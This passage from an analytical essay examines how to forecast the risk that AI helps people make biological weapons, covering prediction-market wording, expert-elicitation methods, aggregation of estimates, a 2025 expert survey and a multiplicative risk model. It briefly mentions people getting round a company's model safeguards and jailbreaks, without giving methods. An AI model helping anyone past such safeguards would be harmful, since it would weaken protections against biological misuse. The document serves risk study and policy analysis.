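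Findings about capability also go out of date quickly. In *AI just created a working virus. The U.S. isn't prepared for that*, the student Feldman described how a Stanford team had, by September 2025, used AI to design the genomes of working viruses that infect bacteria. Whether this overturned the Academies' finding depends on whether a virus counts as designed "de novo", or from scratch, when the models learned from the genomes of natural viruses. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) have since tested seven AI agents built on language models and found that they could at least begin to operate biological design tools, so a committee that left out chatbots today would miss one way of using the tools it meant to assess.

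Another apparent disagreement concerns the use of biological weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* criticises alarming headlines and calls it "unlikely" that AI in its current form will increase the use of these weapons in the next few years. Its argument rests largely on how rarely anyone has used them and how hard they are to produce. Because the article is about attacks, a forecaster can accept its conclusion and also believe that chatbots can already guide a weapon maker. That forecaster has to estimate how often people who could make a weapon with such help would try.

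### Resolution criteria

Forecasters deal with these problems by writing resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether an event has happened. Good criteria define the event, set a deadline and specify what evidence will be used. They also cover how to resolve the question if something unexpected happens, such as a planned study never taking place.

One way to check the wording is the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew the whole future, including what happens in every laboratory and secret meeting, could answer it without asking for clarification. The question "Will AI make biological weapons much easier to develop by 2036?" fails because that person would still have to ask whose success counts and how much easier "much easier" is, even if they knew how well every novice and expert would do in 2036 with and without AI.

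A question can pass this test and still be useless. "Will anyone secretly make a biological weapon with AI's help by 2036?" comes close to passing once somebody defines "help", because the clairvoyant would know about any secret weapon. But the person who has to settle the forecast will have only court records, government reports and scientific papers, and may never learn the truth. A workable question therefore has to depend on something people will be able to observe, usually published evidence of the event instead of the event itself.

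People can disagree about the answer to a forecasting question even when the event is trivial. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* collects disputes from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, including one over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Everyone could see his clothes, but the traders disagreed about whether they counted as a suit. It is much harder to judge whether AI "materially helped to develop a biological weapon", and governments will keep much of the evidence secret.

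### Amodei's claim as a bet

A user of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that users write, tried to turn Amodei's warning into a question. The user quoted Amodei's spoken testimony, which Fox News also reported, and asked whether AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" by the end of 2026. The price of a "yes" share in this market, titled *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, serves as the crowd's probability.

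The question settles points that Amodei left open. It counts a private model, even if only its developer can use it, but not a high-level plan that lacks the important details. The deadline is three years and a few months after the testimony. The quoted passage also leaves out Amodei's condition about safeguards, but this omission matters less than it might because a company can test a private model without safeguards.

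Still, the title and the description set slightly different conditions. The title requires an AI that can "provide" a plan, while the description requires one with sufficient knowledge. A model that has this knowledge but refuses to reveal it would satisfy the description but arguably not the title.

Three undated copies of the market page all show a price of 64%, from 20 traders. This price is hard to interpret without a date. In 2023 it would have meant that traders expected rapid progress over three years, whereas in December 2026 it would mostly reflect doubts about how the market's author will rule.

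One commenter raised those doubts early, predicting that a company whose model reached this level would publish only a vague remark, such as one about a "concerning and extensive capacity" to help with weapons. The author replied that this would not be enough. An announcement that rigorous experiments had shown expert-level knowledge of how to commit bioterrorism probably would be, and the author considered such an announcement roughly equivalent to the danger thresholds Anthropic and OpenAI had set for their own models.

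The companies' admission in 2025 that they *could not rule out* helping a novice was more than a vague remark, but it was not an experiment showing that the models had the knowledge. One reasonable trader could take it as a "yes" and another as no evidence at all. The market price therefore reflects both how likely traders think AI is to have the knowledge and whether they expect convincing evidence of it to reach the question's author. Someone who was 90% sure that AI would have the knowledge by the deadline, but gave only a 70% chance that convincing evidence would then reach the author, should put the probability of a "yes" at 0.90 × 0.70, or 63%, which is almost exactly the market price.

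A "no" would not show that Amodei was wrong either, because if he meant a 25% chance by "substantial risk", he already considered "no" the more likely outcome.

Other market authors have tried to close these gaps, with mixed success. Manifold's *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* compared people who had language models with people who did not, named two outside referees for ambiguous cases, and specified that the bet would be cancelled if no suitable study appeared. For a yes, the group with AI had to get "far easier access" to dangerous agents, where "access" meant only a plan that experts considered workable. A commenter argued that any statistically significant advantage should be enough, which is a much lower bar because a large study can detect a very small benefit. The rules counted "far easier" as yes and "little change" as no, but did not cover a moderate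 improvement, which was a plausible result.

Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* has a misleading title. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, but the full question also covers sophisticated cyberattacks and other severe harm, so a model that helped only hackers would count as a "yes". The four traders on the page gave a 57% chance by the start of 2026, 75% by the start of 2027 and 87% by the start of 2030, but none of these figures can be used as a probability about biology.

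Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*, which asks about people with only a high-school education, has the broadest rules. It had a price of 70%, which is largely a forecast of what officials and experts will write. Any one of five events before 2030 produces a "yes". One is a court or investigators finding that AI materially enabled a real attempt. Another is a new regulation that cites the danger from non-experts, which a government could pass as a precaution even if AI had helped nobody. A third is the *International AI Safety Report* stating that AI has materially lowered barriers for non-experts. The January 2025 edition already described AI as "lowering some barriers" for novices and experts alike, so stronger wording in a later edition could be enough for a "yes".

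### One sentence, three questions

The claim "AI could be very helpful for making biological weapons" can become at least three questions about the period through 2036.

| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability | By 31 December 2036, will a randomised trial find that people without laboratory training are at least three times as likely to complete a set of difficult, harmless laboratory tasks with AI as with the internet alone? |
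| Attempt | Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, will a court or a national government publish a finding that somebody tried to make a biological weapon in order to harm people, and that AI materially helped? |
| Epidemic | Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036, will somebody deliberately start an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people by the end of that period? |

The capability question is the closest to the original sentence, and it specifies everything except the probability, which the forecaster supplies. The trial still needs some conditions. Independent specialists should choose the tasks before it starts, and participants should use the best model available at the time with its safeguards switched off, because refusals would hide a dangerous capability. The internet-only group's success rate must also be low enough to leave room for a large increase. If 40% of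 that group completed the tasks, even a perfect AI could raise success only to 100%, which is 2.5 times as high, so the answer would have to be "no".

The trial also has to be big enough. If two people out of 100 succeed without AI and six out of 100 succeed with it, the ratio is three, but luck could easily explain the difference. The rules should require the range of statistical uncertainty to exclude "no benefit" and should cancel the question if nobody runs a suitable trial.

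A written test would be cheaper, but one chosen in 2026 is unlikely to still be useful in 2036. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in existing biology tests are no longer informative about new models. A question that depended on one of these tests might be settled years before the deadline and reveal nothing about the rest of the decade.

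The capability question doesn't cover whether someone could build a weapon. Participants in a trial get a laboratory, materials and supervision, and they have no reason to hide. A "yes" would show that AI removes one obstacle, but not how much the others matter. We would also learn little about how much AI helps experts, who might be the more dangerous people to help.

The attempt question again covers malice and real-world events, but it requires a judgement about intent, which can be hard to make. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes, in its account of Anthropic's September report, that people had got round the company's safeguards. It also notes that they were "working scientists" and that the company did not assert "that they intended harm". These cases would not count under the wording in the table. Without the words about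 harming people, they might count, and the answer could be "yes" because researchers had broken a company's rules.

"Materially helped" is also a weak point. By 2036 a plotter will probably use AI as an everyday tool, like a phone, and investigators may find his conversations with it whether or not they made any difference. Suppose five people make a serious attempt during the decade, the same number as without AI, and each has a 30% chance of ending up in an official finding that mentions AI's help. The chance of at least one such finding is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The forecast is high even though AI has caused no additional attempts and perhaps no additional success. The question could also miss a real case because a government may keep it secret.

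The epidemic question covers the outcome people fear most, and deaths are easier to measure than how much AI helped. But someone would have to establish that the outbreak was deliberate, and governments and scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began. The rules for answering the question might require a finding by the World Health Organization, or by several governments that do not usually agree with each other.

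This question doesn't mention AI, and adding it would make the question more ambiguous. Manifold's *Will an AI system design a pathogen* asks whether a pathogen designed by AI will lead the World Health Organization to declare an emergency by the end of July 2030. One trader estimated a 20% chance that AI would design a pathogen unaided and a 90% chance that it would do so with significant human input, then a 10% chance of escape from a laboratory and a 50% chance of enough spread to cause an emergency. Multiplying these gives 1% if the AI has to work alone and 4.5% if people can help, so the estimate changes more than fourfold depending on what "design" means. The market's price, 21%, was well above both figures.

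A forecast that leaves out AI does not show how much of the danger comes from AI. In October 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* reported a 7% chance that human bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030. The question also covers accidents and diseases of animals and plants, so the 7% does not estimate the risk of a deliberate human epidemic. One remedy is to ask for the same probability under different assumptions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its participants how likely a human-caused epidemic would be if AI enabled 10% of non-experts to complete a specified laboratory task, and again if it enabled 50%. Both versions describe the epidemic in the same words and measure "much easier" by the share of non-experts AI enables to do the task.

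An expert might sensibly answer 60% to the capability question, 80% to the attempt question and 3% to the epidemic question. She can consider a documented attempt more likely than the capability because an attempt needs only one person and some help, while the capability question depends on a trial showing a threefold effect across a whole group. All three numbers are fair translations of "AI could be very helpful for making biological weapons", so a newspaper could use any of them in its headline.

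### Why speakers stay vague

Some vagueness protects the public. Amodei told the senators that he would describe his findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered them private briefings. The January 2025 safety report lists secrecy requirements and bans on testing among the reasons AI's real effect on weapons is unclear, and notes that key evidence about attackers and the technical obstacles they face stays confidential. This justifies leaving the task partly unspecified, but not omitting the date or the probability, which would not help anyone build a weapon.

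Reputation is another reason to avoid numbers. A person who gives a 15% chance may look alarmist if nothing happens and complacent if something does, while a person who says "could" is safe either way. Groups also have to agree on the wording. The NTI signatories include academics, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and employees of a DNA manufacturer and an AI company. They would probably have struggled to agree on a number, but they could all sign a statement with a looser verb.

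Many speakers also want to warn people, and a low probability can sound reassuring. A 3% chance of a catastrophe may justify a great deal of spending, but few campaigners would advertise that figure. Amodei told the senators that he was there to "see ahead and warn about risks", and he recommended controls on chips, testing of new models and research into how to test them. A warning like this succeeds if people act on it and the danger never arrives, so the person giving it has little reason to want a forecast that can be scored. Journalists have a similar incentive to leave out the size of a risk. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reports that any advances in these capabilities "raise the risk of misuse". That may well be true, but the phrase could describe a rise from 1% to 1.01% or from 1% to 20%.

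Speakers are also sometimes vague because they don't know. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warned that AI "could soon assist" people in developing biological weapons, and in the same sentence called the evidence "limited and contested". This wording is honest, but an uncertain speaker can still choose a date. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja says he and his co-authors believe very powerful AI may arrive "soon", then attaches probabilities to dated events to give readers "a clear basis for disagreement".

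Even a speaker with secrets to keep could do something similar. Amodei could have told the senators there was a 30% chance that a model without safeguards would pass a particular test by July 2026, and handed them the test in a sealed envelope. The public would have learned nothing about how to make a weapon, and the committee could have opened the envelope three years later and checked whether a model had passed.

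## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

Past cases can't settle how likely a human-caused epidemic is, so anyone who wants a probability has to ask people for one. If a journalist phones a virologist, the answer will depend on which virologist picks up, how the journalist words the question and what numbers came up earlier in the conversation. An elicitation is a structured procedure for limiting these influences, but it can't supply knowledge that the participants lack.

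### From a panel to revised answers

Organisers usually want two kinds of people. Biologists and biosecurity specialists know what is hard about the laboratory work. Superforecasters know less biology, but they have a measured record of accuracy and tend to start from how often similar things have happened. Few people are good at both biology and forecasting, and fewer also follow AI closely.

The choice of panel can decide the result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, on catastrophes that might happen by 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that 170 people took part, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts, and calls their forecasts of biological catastrophes probably the best in the world. The forum post *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered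 pandemics* is more critical, saying that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement very concerned about such catastrophes, and that the 12 participants with a background in synthetic biology were graduate students. Experts recruited through groups concerned about a danger will probably rate it higher than their profession as a whole does.

Panellists then train on questions with known answers, which shows them how often the truth falls outside ranges they were 90% sure of. They also get a shared briefing on the resolution criteria and the evidence. The order of the briefing needs care, because opening with AI test scores may produce higher probability estimates than opening with the record of failed attacks.

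Each panellist then writes down a first estimate in private. If a famous professor starts the meeting by saying 5%, a colleague who would have written 0.1% may say 1%, and the organisers will never learn about the 0.1%. Estimates from five people who have all heard the professor also provide less evidence than five made without hearing him or her.

Panellists see each other's figures and reasons only after this. One of them may know a fact that the rest have missed, or may have read the question differently, for example by counting laboratory accidents. Sharing reasons is awkward for biological weapons because a detailed argument for a high probability could also help an attacker. The 2022 tournament therefore left written reasons out of its questions on pathogen catastrophes, according to Williams in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* As a result, readers can't check the reasoning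 behind those forecasts.

Finally, panellists revise their estimates, again in private. In the 2022 tournament they did so twice, first after talking in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and then after the organisers had merged each superforecaster group with an expert group.

In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to estimate the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results of a laboratory trial with novices, saw the group's forecasts and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates moved much closer together.

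The institute correctly describes this as growing consensus, but a consensus can form around a wrong number. People may change their forecasts because an argument has persuaded them or because they dislike being the odd one out. The participants received the trial results and each other's forecasts together, so it is hard to tell which influenced them.

### Delphi and IDEA

The best-known procedure of this kind is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Panellists do not meet. A facilitator collects their estimates and reasons, circulates an anonymous summary and asks again, usually for several rounds. Anonymity keeps a senior person's rank from swaying the others. But panellists can't easily question each other, and seeing the middle of the group's estimates after each round tempts them to move their own towards it.

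The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter version that allows conversation. Panellists research the question and answer privately, then discuss the anonymised answers, often by phone or online. They then give a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these. The discussion is meant to clear up misreadings and share evidence, and panellists who still think the others are wrong can keep their original estimates.

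IDEA also fixes the order of the questions. A panellist gives the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then her best guess, because people who start with a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it. For a measurable quantity, such as the share of novices who will complete a task, she also says how sure she is that her range contains the true value.

The facilitator uses this last answer to convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose a panellist gives a range of 10% to 30% with a best guess of 20%, and is 60% sure of the range. To turn it into a 90% interval, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 90/60, or 1.5. That distance grows from 10 percentage points to 15, so the interval becomes 5% to 35%. This is a rough convention, but without it two panellists could report the same range with different levels of confidence.

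Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, chose IDEA for estimating how much AI adds to various dangers. They note that the nuclear industry has long used expert elicitation because accidents are so rare. So far they have mostly applied their method to cyberattacks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used their own guesses in a similar model of cyberattacks and wrote that a mature version should replace them with estimates from IDEA. Of the nine attack scenarios they reviewed from earlier work, only one had estimates of AI's effect that human experts had checked. Panels take a lot of expert time, and many published risk figures come from the authors alone.

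### Combining the answers

However the panel reaches its answers, people usually want a single number. They can combine the answers using the mean, the median or the geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* answers together and takes the *n*th root, so that it averages them by ratio.

Suppose five experts put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5% and 20%. The table shows each method's result for this panel and for two slightly different ones.

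| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five answers | 4.19% | 0.3% | 0.43% |
| Without the 20% answer | 0.24% | 0.2% | 0.17% |
| All five, but the lowest is 0.0001% | 4.18% | 0.3% | 0.12% |

One person's answer of 20% makes the mean about eighteen times as high and the geometric mean 2.6 times as high, but hardly affects the median. The geometric mean's weakness, shown in the last row, is that an extremely low answer lowers it a lot. If even one person answers 0%, the geometric mean of the whole panel is zero.

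When one of five experts gives a much higher probability than the others, the best way to combine their answers depends on why. If he typed 20% when he meant 0.20%, the median is the safest choice. If he has worked in a weapons programme and knows something the others don't, taking the median discards the most valuable answer on the panel. An official who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right should use the mean, since a one-in-five chance that the risk is 20% is alarming by itself. If the panel published every answer without names, readers could choose a method for themselves.

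Taking the median of experts' ranges can also hide how far the experts disagree. Righetti asked eleven reviewers for low, middle and high estimates (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles) and took the median of each. The result describes how unsure a typical reviewer is. If three people give ranges of 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1% and 1–10%, the median range is 0.1–1%, although two of the three think the true value lies outside it. Murray and colleagues turn each expert's range into a probability distribution and use a computer to draw thousands of values from all of them, which produces a wider range when the experts disagree.

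### Trouble below 1%

Kucharski's quiz also showed that people tend to round probabilities, which does the most harm when the probabilities are very small. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites research by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found in 2015 that typical forecasters favoured multiples of 10%, while superforecasters most often gave numbers that were not round, such as 37%. Rounding 37% to 40% does little harm, but rounding 0.3% to the nearest whole number gives zero, and rounding it up to 1% more than triples it.

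The error from rounding depends on how the organisers combine the answers. Suppose ten people all believe the risk is 0.3%, but the form accepts only whole percentages. Seven enter 0% and three enter 1%. The mean is still 0.3%, but the median is 0%, and a reader given only the median would conclude that the panel saw no danger.

The form can also ask for odds, such as "1 in 300" instead of about 0.3%. The same person can give different answers in the two formats, even though they are mathematically equivalent. On a scale from 0% to 100%, 1% is near the bottom and feels like a way of saying "hardly any chance". On a form that says "1 in ___", 100 looks like a rather small number, so to express the same belief she may well enter 10,000, which makes her answer a hundred times lower.

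Each format also leads to its own mistakes. A person who thinks in fractions may enter 0.03 in a percentage box when he means 3%. With odds, a larger number means a smaller risk, and a tired panellist can easily get this backwards.

An organiser can ask for both formats, show each panellist the conversion and let her correct any mismatch. Comparisons also help. A risk of 1.5% is close to the chance of six heads in a row from a fair coin, and 0.3% is a little less than the chance of eight. The organiser can also ask first for a broad band, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and then for a figure within it. Murray and colleagues describe a method that uses only such bands, each covering an order of magnitude or more. This makes the answers less precise, but the panel's estimates may not have been more precise than the bands.

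Events this rare also make it hard to reward accuracy. The organisers of the 2022 tournament experimented with bonuses for people who wrote persuasive reasons and correctly predicted what other participants would forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Organisers can pay these bonuses within months instead of decades, but a person can earn part of one by correctly predicting the other participants' forecasts, even if those forecasts are all wrong.

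### The 2025 study

The 0.3% and 1.5% figures come from a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which calls it the largest study of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. Its summary of the results, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, says the experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, researchers at biosecurity think tanks and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of the 46 experts, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

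The question covered any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, not just attacks. In its later survey the institute defined "human-caused" to include accidents such as a laboratory leak, so these figures are not estimates of the risk of a biological attack alone.

Participants then gave the probability again under thirteen assumptions about what language models could do. For the results that the institute charted, they had to imagine that tests in the first quarter of 2026 had found the capability. They answered the questions about AI enabling 10% or 50% of non-experts to do a laboratory task both with and without safeguards. These were the experts' main median answers:

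| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to complete the task | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

Under one set of safeguards, companies would have to keep their most advanced AI models proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them, and protect them against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's refusals. Under the other, the major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers and orders. Together, the two sets removed 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability had added. A government that can adopt only one set can't use the combined figure to choose between them.

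The order of the two middle rows is odd. The experts' median was slightly higher for a high score on a written test than for half of all untrained people being able to do the work, which is surely a bigger change in the world. With so few experts, the difference may be noise. The experts may also have taken the test result as a sign of how fast AI in general was moving.

Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, told TIME that because AI can now help amateurs troubleshoot failing experiments, the expertise needed to start a pandemic "could become accessible to many, many more people". Safety experts had long regarded the difficulty of this work as one of the main obstacles for terrorists. The experts also saw value in having models refuse dangerous requests, and in interviews researchers welcomed the companies' efforts to make them do so.

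Superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts. In a forum discussion titled *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive wrote that the two groups have tended to be relatively aligned on biological risks from AI. They disagreed more in 2022, when superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities than the experts for biological catastrophes. However, Williams notes that the two medians for natural pathogens were close, at 1% and 0.85%.

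Two groups can have similar medians even when the members of each disagree widely, and the error bars on the institute's chart don't show that disagreement. In its later survey about nearly the same event, the median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. The middle half of the answers therefore spanned a two-hundredfold range, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100, which is much larger than a fivefold rise in the median.

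### How far to trust "fivefold"

TIME reported the study under the headline "Today’s AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The word "pandemics" overstates what participants were asked about, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people may stay within one country. The article's opening overstated the result further by suggesting that the risk might be five times what it had been a year earlier. Participants had compared two forecasts for 2028, one of which included an added assumption about AI, and none had been asked to compare 2025 with 2024.

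The 0.3% is also not the risk in a world where AI fails the test. Participants gave it without any assumption, so it already includes some chance that AI would pass. Take an expert who gave both median answers and thought that AI had a 10% chance of passing by early 2026. Her overall risk has to be the weighted average of the two cases:

0.10 × 1.5% + 0.90 × *x* = 0.3%, so *x* ≈ 0.17%.

She therefore thinks the risk is about nine times as high if AI passes as if it does not. If she had put the chance of passing at 20%, the case in which AI passes would contribute 0.3% by itself, leaving no risk if it does not pass. At any higher chance, her answers would contradict each other. They make sense only if she thought a pass was unlikely, as most participants did.

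None of this shows that passing the test *causes* the extra risk. Suppose the same expert believes AI has a 10% chance of advancing quickly and will otherwise advance slowly. If it advances quickly, it will pass the test, and the risk will be 1.5% because of everything else that comes with rapid progress, such as better design tools and less time to prepare defences. If it advances slowly, it will fail the test, and the risk will be 0.17%. She would give the same survey answers as before, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test. But a company that made its model fail the test, say by removing virology from its training, would not reduce the risk.

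In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts' forecasts implied that the risk of AI causing a global catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was five times as high if AI progressed rapidly as if it progressed slowly. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. That survey concerned a far worse event, so the matching factor of five is a coincidence.

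The bias can also run the other way if an expert lowers her conditional forecast because she assumes that a worrying test result would prompt companies to add safeguards. Her answers would then understate the capability's direct effect. The same caution applies to the 0.4% with safeguards, since people in a world where every major economy screens DNA orders are probably taking the danger seriously in other ways too. Researchers could get closer to a causal estimate by asking people to compare two worlds in which AI in general advances equally fast and only the virology skill differs.

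"Fivefold" is also a ratio of two medians, which need not be what a typical expert believed. In this invented panel the medians are the same as in the study:

| Expert | No assumption | If AI passes the test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 1.5% | 30 |
| B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| C | 0.3% | 0.45% | 1.5 |
| D | 1% | 2% | 2 |
| E | 2% | 3% | 1.5 |
| Median | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.5 |

The medians rise fivefold, yet four of the five experts think the risk would at most double. The two medians come from different people, C and A. In another panel with the same fivefold rise, the typical expert's ratio could be well above five. Readers need the individual ratios to distinguish these cases.

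The later survey provides a loose check on these forecasts. An AI system had met the test condition by then, so a panel that agreed with the first one should have put the risk for 2028 near 1.5%. The second panel's median was 0.3%, even though its question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The second panel consisted of different people, many of them superforecasters, and some may not have known about the test result. Or people may react more strongly to an imagined breakthrough than to a real one that has already happened without any visible disaster. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the original experts again, which would be a much better test because it would show whether they had changed their estimates as they said they would.

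The last difficulty is who took part. According to the forum post on engineered pandemics, the institute invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect between 5 and 15 hours of work. Of those invited, 46 (3%) finished. People willing to spend that long on the survey may well be those who already worry about the subject.

A low response rate can badly distort a panel. If 300 of the 1,500 people invited were very worried about AI and biology, and 8% of them took part compared with a little under 2% of the rest, the panel would have 24 worried members and 22 unworried ones. More than half of the panel would be worried, compared with a fifth of the people invited. A confidence interval around the median doesn't correct for this, because it accounts only for random sampling error. The bias could also go in the other direction if the most worried experts were often too busy to take part.

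The similar answers from superforecasters are some reassurance, since the institute invited them for their record in geopolitical forecasting and not for their interest in biology. The institute has since added a panel of AI models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes how these models search the web and forecast catastrophic risks, including biological ones, every week. They also forecast how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Using models solves the problem of the response rate, but they are trained on much the same articles that human experts write and read, so their agreement with a human panel would only weakly confirm its forecasts.

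As a remedy, the forum post proposes a large survey of virologists and biosecurity experts that doesn't select people for their concern. One commenter replied that virologists would not be especially good at judging the risk from AI. The commenter would rather ask them about specific points within their experience, such as whether a first-timer could carry out a key laboratory technique, because a single measure of how much people fear a pandemic "isn’t the right level of detail".

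## Building an estimate from its parts

Analysts can estimate the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic by asking specialists about the parts they know and multiplying the answers, since nobody is an expert on the whole risk. A virologist knows how often beginners fail in the laboratory, a terrorism researcher knows how rarely anyone tries to kill at random, and an epidemiologist knows how outbreaks grow.

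Engineers developed this approach for accidents too rare to estimate from past cases. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by breaking it down into smaller failures, such as valve failures, that happen often enough to have a known rate.

Splitting the risk into parts also helps show where people disagree. If one person puts the annual risk at 0.1% and another at 1%, they may agree about the science and differ only over how many people want to start an epidemic.

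### Six numbers multiplied together

Righetti's 2025 model, published by the research organisation GovAI, covers one kind of attack. Somebody acting alone, or in a group of up to five that takes no orders from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a known virus and releases it. The model has six inputs:

| Input | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Number of people with a given level of training and enough money for equipment |
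| L | Share of them who could make the virus in a working laboratory |
| O | Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles and not be stopped |
| R | Share of those who would try in a given year, for at least a month |
| E | Chance that a release causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths |
| D | Number of deaths if it does |

The formula is

annual deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D.

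Leaving out D gives the annual chance of an epidemic. Righetti estimates the first four inputs separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, for science and engineering graduates, and for everyone else, then adds the results for the three groups. An arrow in the next table marks a value that changes in the scenario with AI help.

| Input | Biology doctorates | Graduates | Everyone else |
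|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

E is 20% and D is 2.5 million for all three groups, with or without AI. For biology doctorates at baseline, the annual chance of an attack is therefore

150,000 × 0.20 × 0.67 × 0.0000003 ≈ 0.6%.

The same calculation for the other groups gives:

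| | Baseline | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Attack by a biology doctorate | 0.60% | 1.21% |
| Attack by a graduate | 0.16% | 3.43% |
| Attack by anyone else | 0.05% | 1.04% |
| Any attack | 0.81% | 5.68% |
| Epidemic (20% of the row above) | 0.16% | 1.14% |

The first four rows are expected numbers of attacks per year, which are almost the same as probabilities when they are this small. Righetti reports 0.15% for the baseline and 1.05% with AI.

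Righetti estimates that AI help would increase the number of people able to carry out such an attack elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The risk would rise only sevenfold because people with biology doctorates account for about three-quarters of the baseline risk, and AI would only double their success rate.

### Checking the arithmetic

In Righetti's summary table, the row labeled "% would still be caught or stopped" must actually show the percentage who get through. It lists 67% for biology doctorates and 33% for the other two groups, which under that label would make the best-trained people the most likely to be caught. But Righetti argues elsewhere that they would do better at this stage because their work looks more legitimate, and a table in the body of the report labels the same quantity a success rate.

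The summary table's rounded inputs give a baseline of about 0.17% whether the row lists people who get through or people who are stopped, so the baseline alone is not enough to determine which reading is right. With AI help, the inputs give 1.4% on the first reading and 2.4% on the second. The lower figure is closer to Righetti's 1.05%, and replacing 33% with the 26% used in the body of the report reduces it to the 1.14% in the table above.

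The small remaining difference arises because Righetti ran a Monte Carlo simulation rather than multiplying only the best guesses. A computer picked a value for each input from its range, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. The reported 0.15% is the median of the results.

A simulation's median can be lower than the product of the best guesses. Suppose the share of graduates who could succeed in the laboratory is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.5% or 2.4%. An analyst might reasonably use the average, 1%, as a best guess, but two-thirds of the simulated runs will use 0.5% or less. In Righetti's simulation, the chance of an attack by someone with a biology doctorate comes out at 0.35%, compared with 0.6% from multiplying the best guesses.

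Combining the groups raises the median again. The simulated medians for the three groups are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05%, which add up to 0.5%, but Righetti gives a median of about 1% for all three combined. The combined median is higher because in many runs at least one group comes out far above its own median.

For deaths, the choice between medians and averages matters much more. Multiplying the best guesses gives about 4,000 deaths a year at baseline and 28,000 with AI, whereas Righetti reports 2,000 and 14,000. Righetti calls the reported figures expected deaths, but they are medians across the simulated runs, and "expected" normally means the average. If the results have the skewed, lognormal shape that Righetti assumes for most inputs, the reported range implies an average of roughly 8,000 deaths a year at baseline, four times the median. An official comparing this danger with other causes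 of death should use the average, because rare disasters account for most of the deaths.

### What the scenario with AI assumes

The scenario starts from two imagined test results, which Righetti calls capability thresholds. To reach the "AI Lab Coach" threshold, AI must raise the share of graduates who complete a difficult virology task by ten percentage points in a three-month randomised trial with 100 participants. One group would use the best available models with refusals removed, and the other would have the internet and AI about as good as the best models of 2023.

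The "AI Ops Coach" threshold would be met if graduates used AI to write attack plans that received an average score of 7 out of 9 from a panel appointed by the American national security community. In a 2023 study, plans by teams of three who had only the internet scored 3.5.

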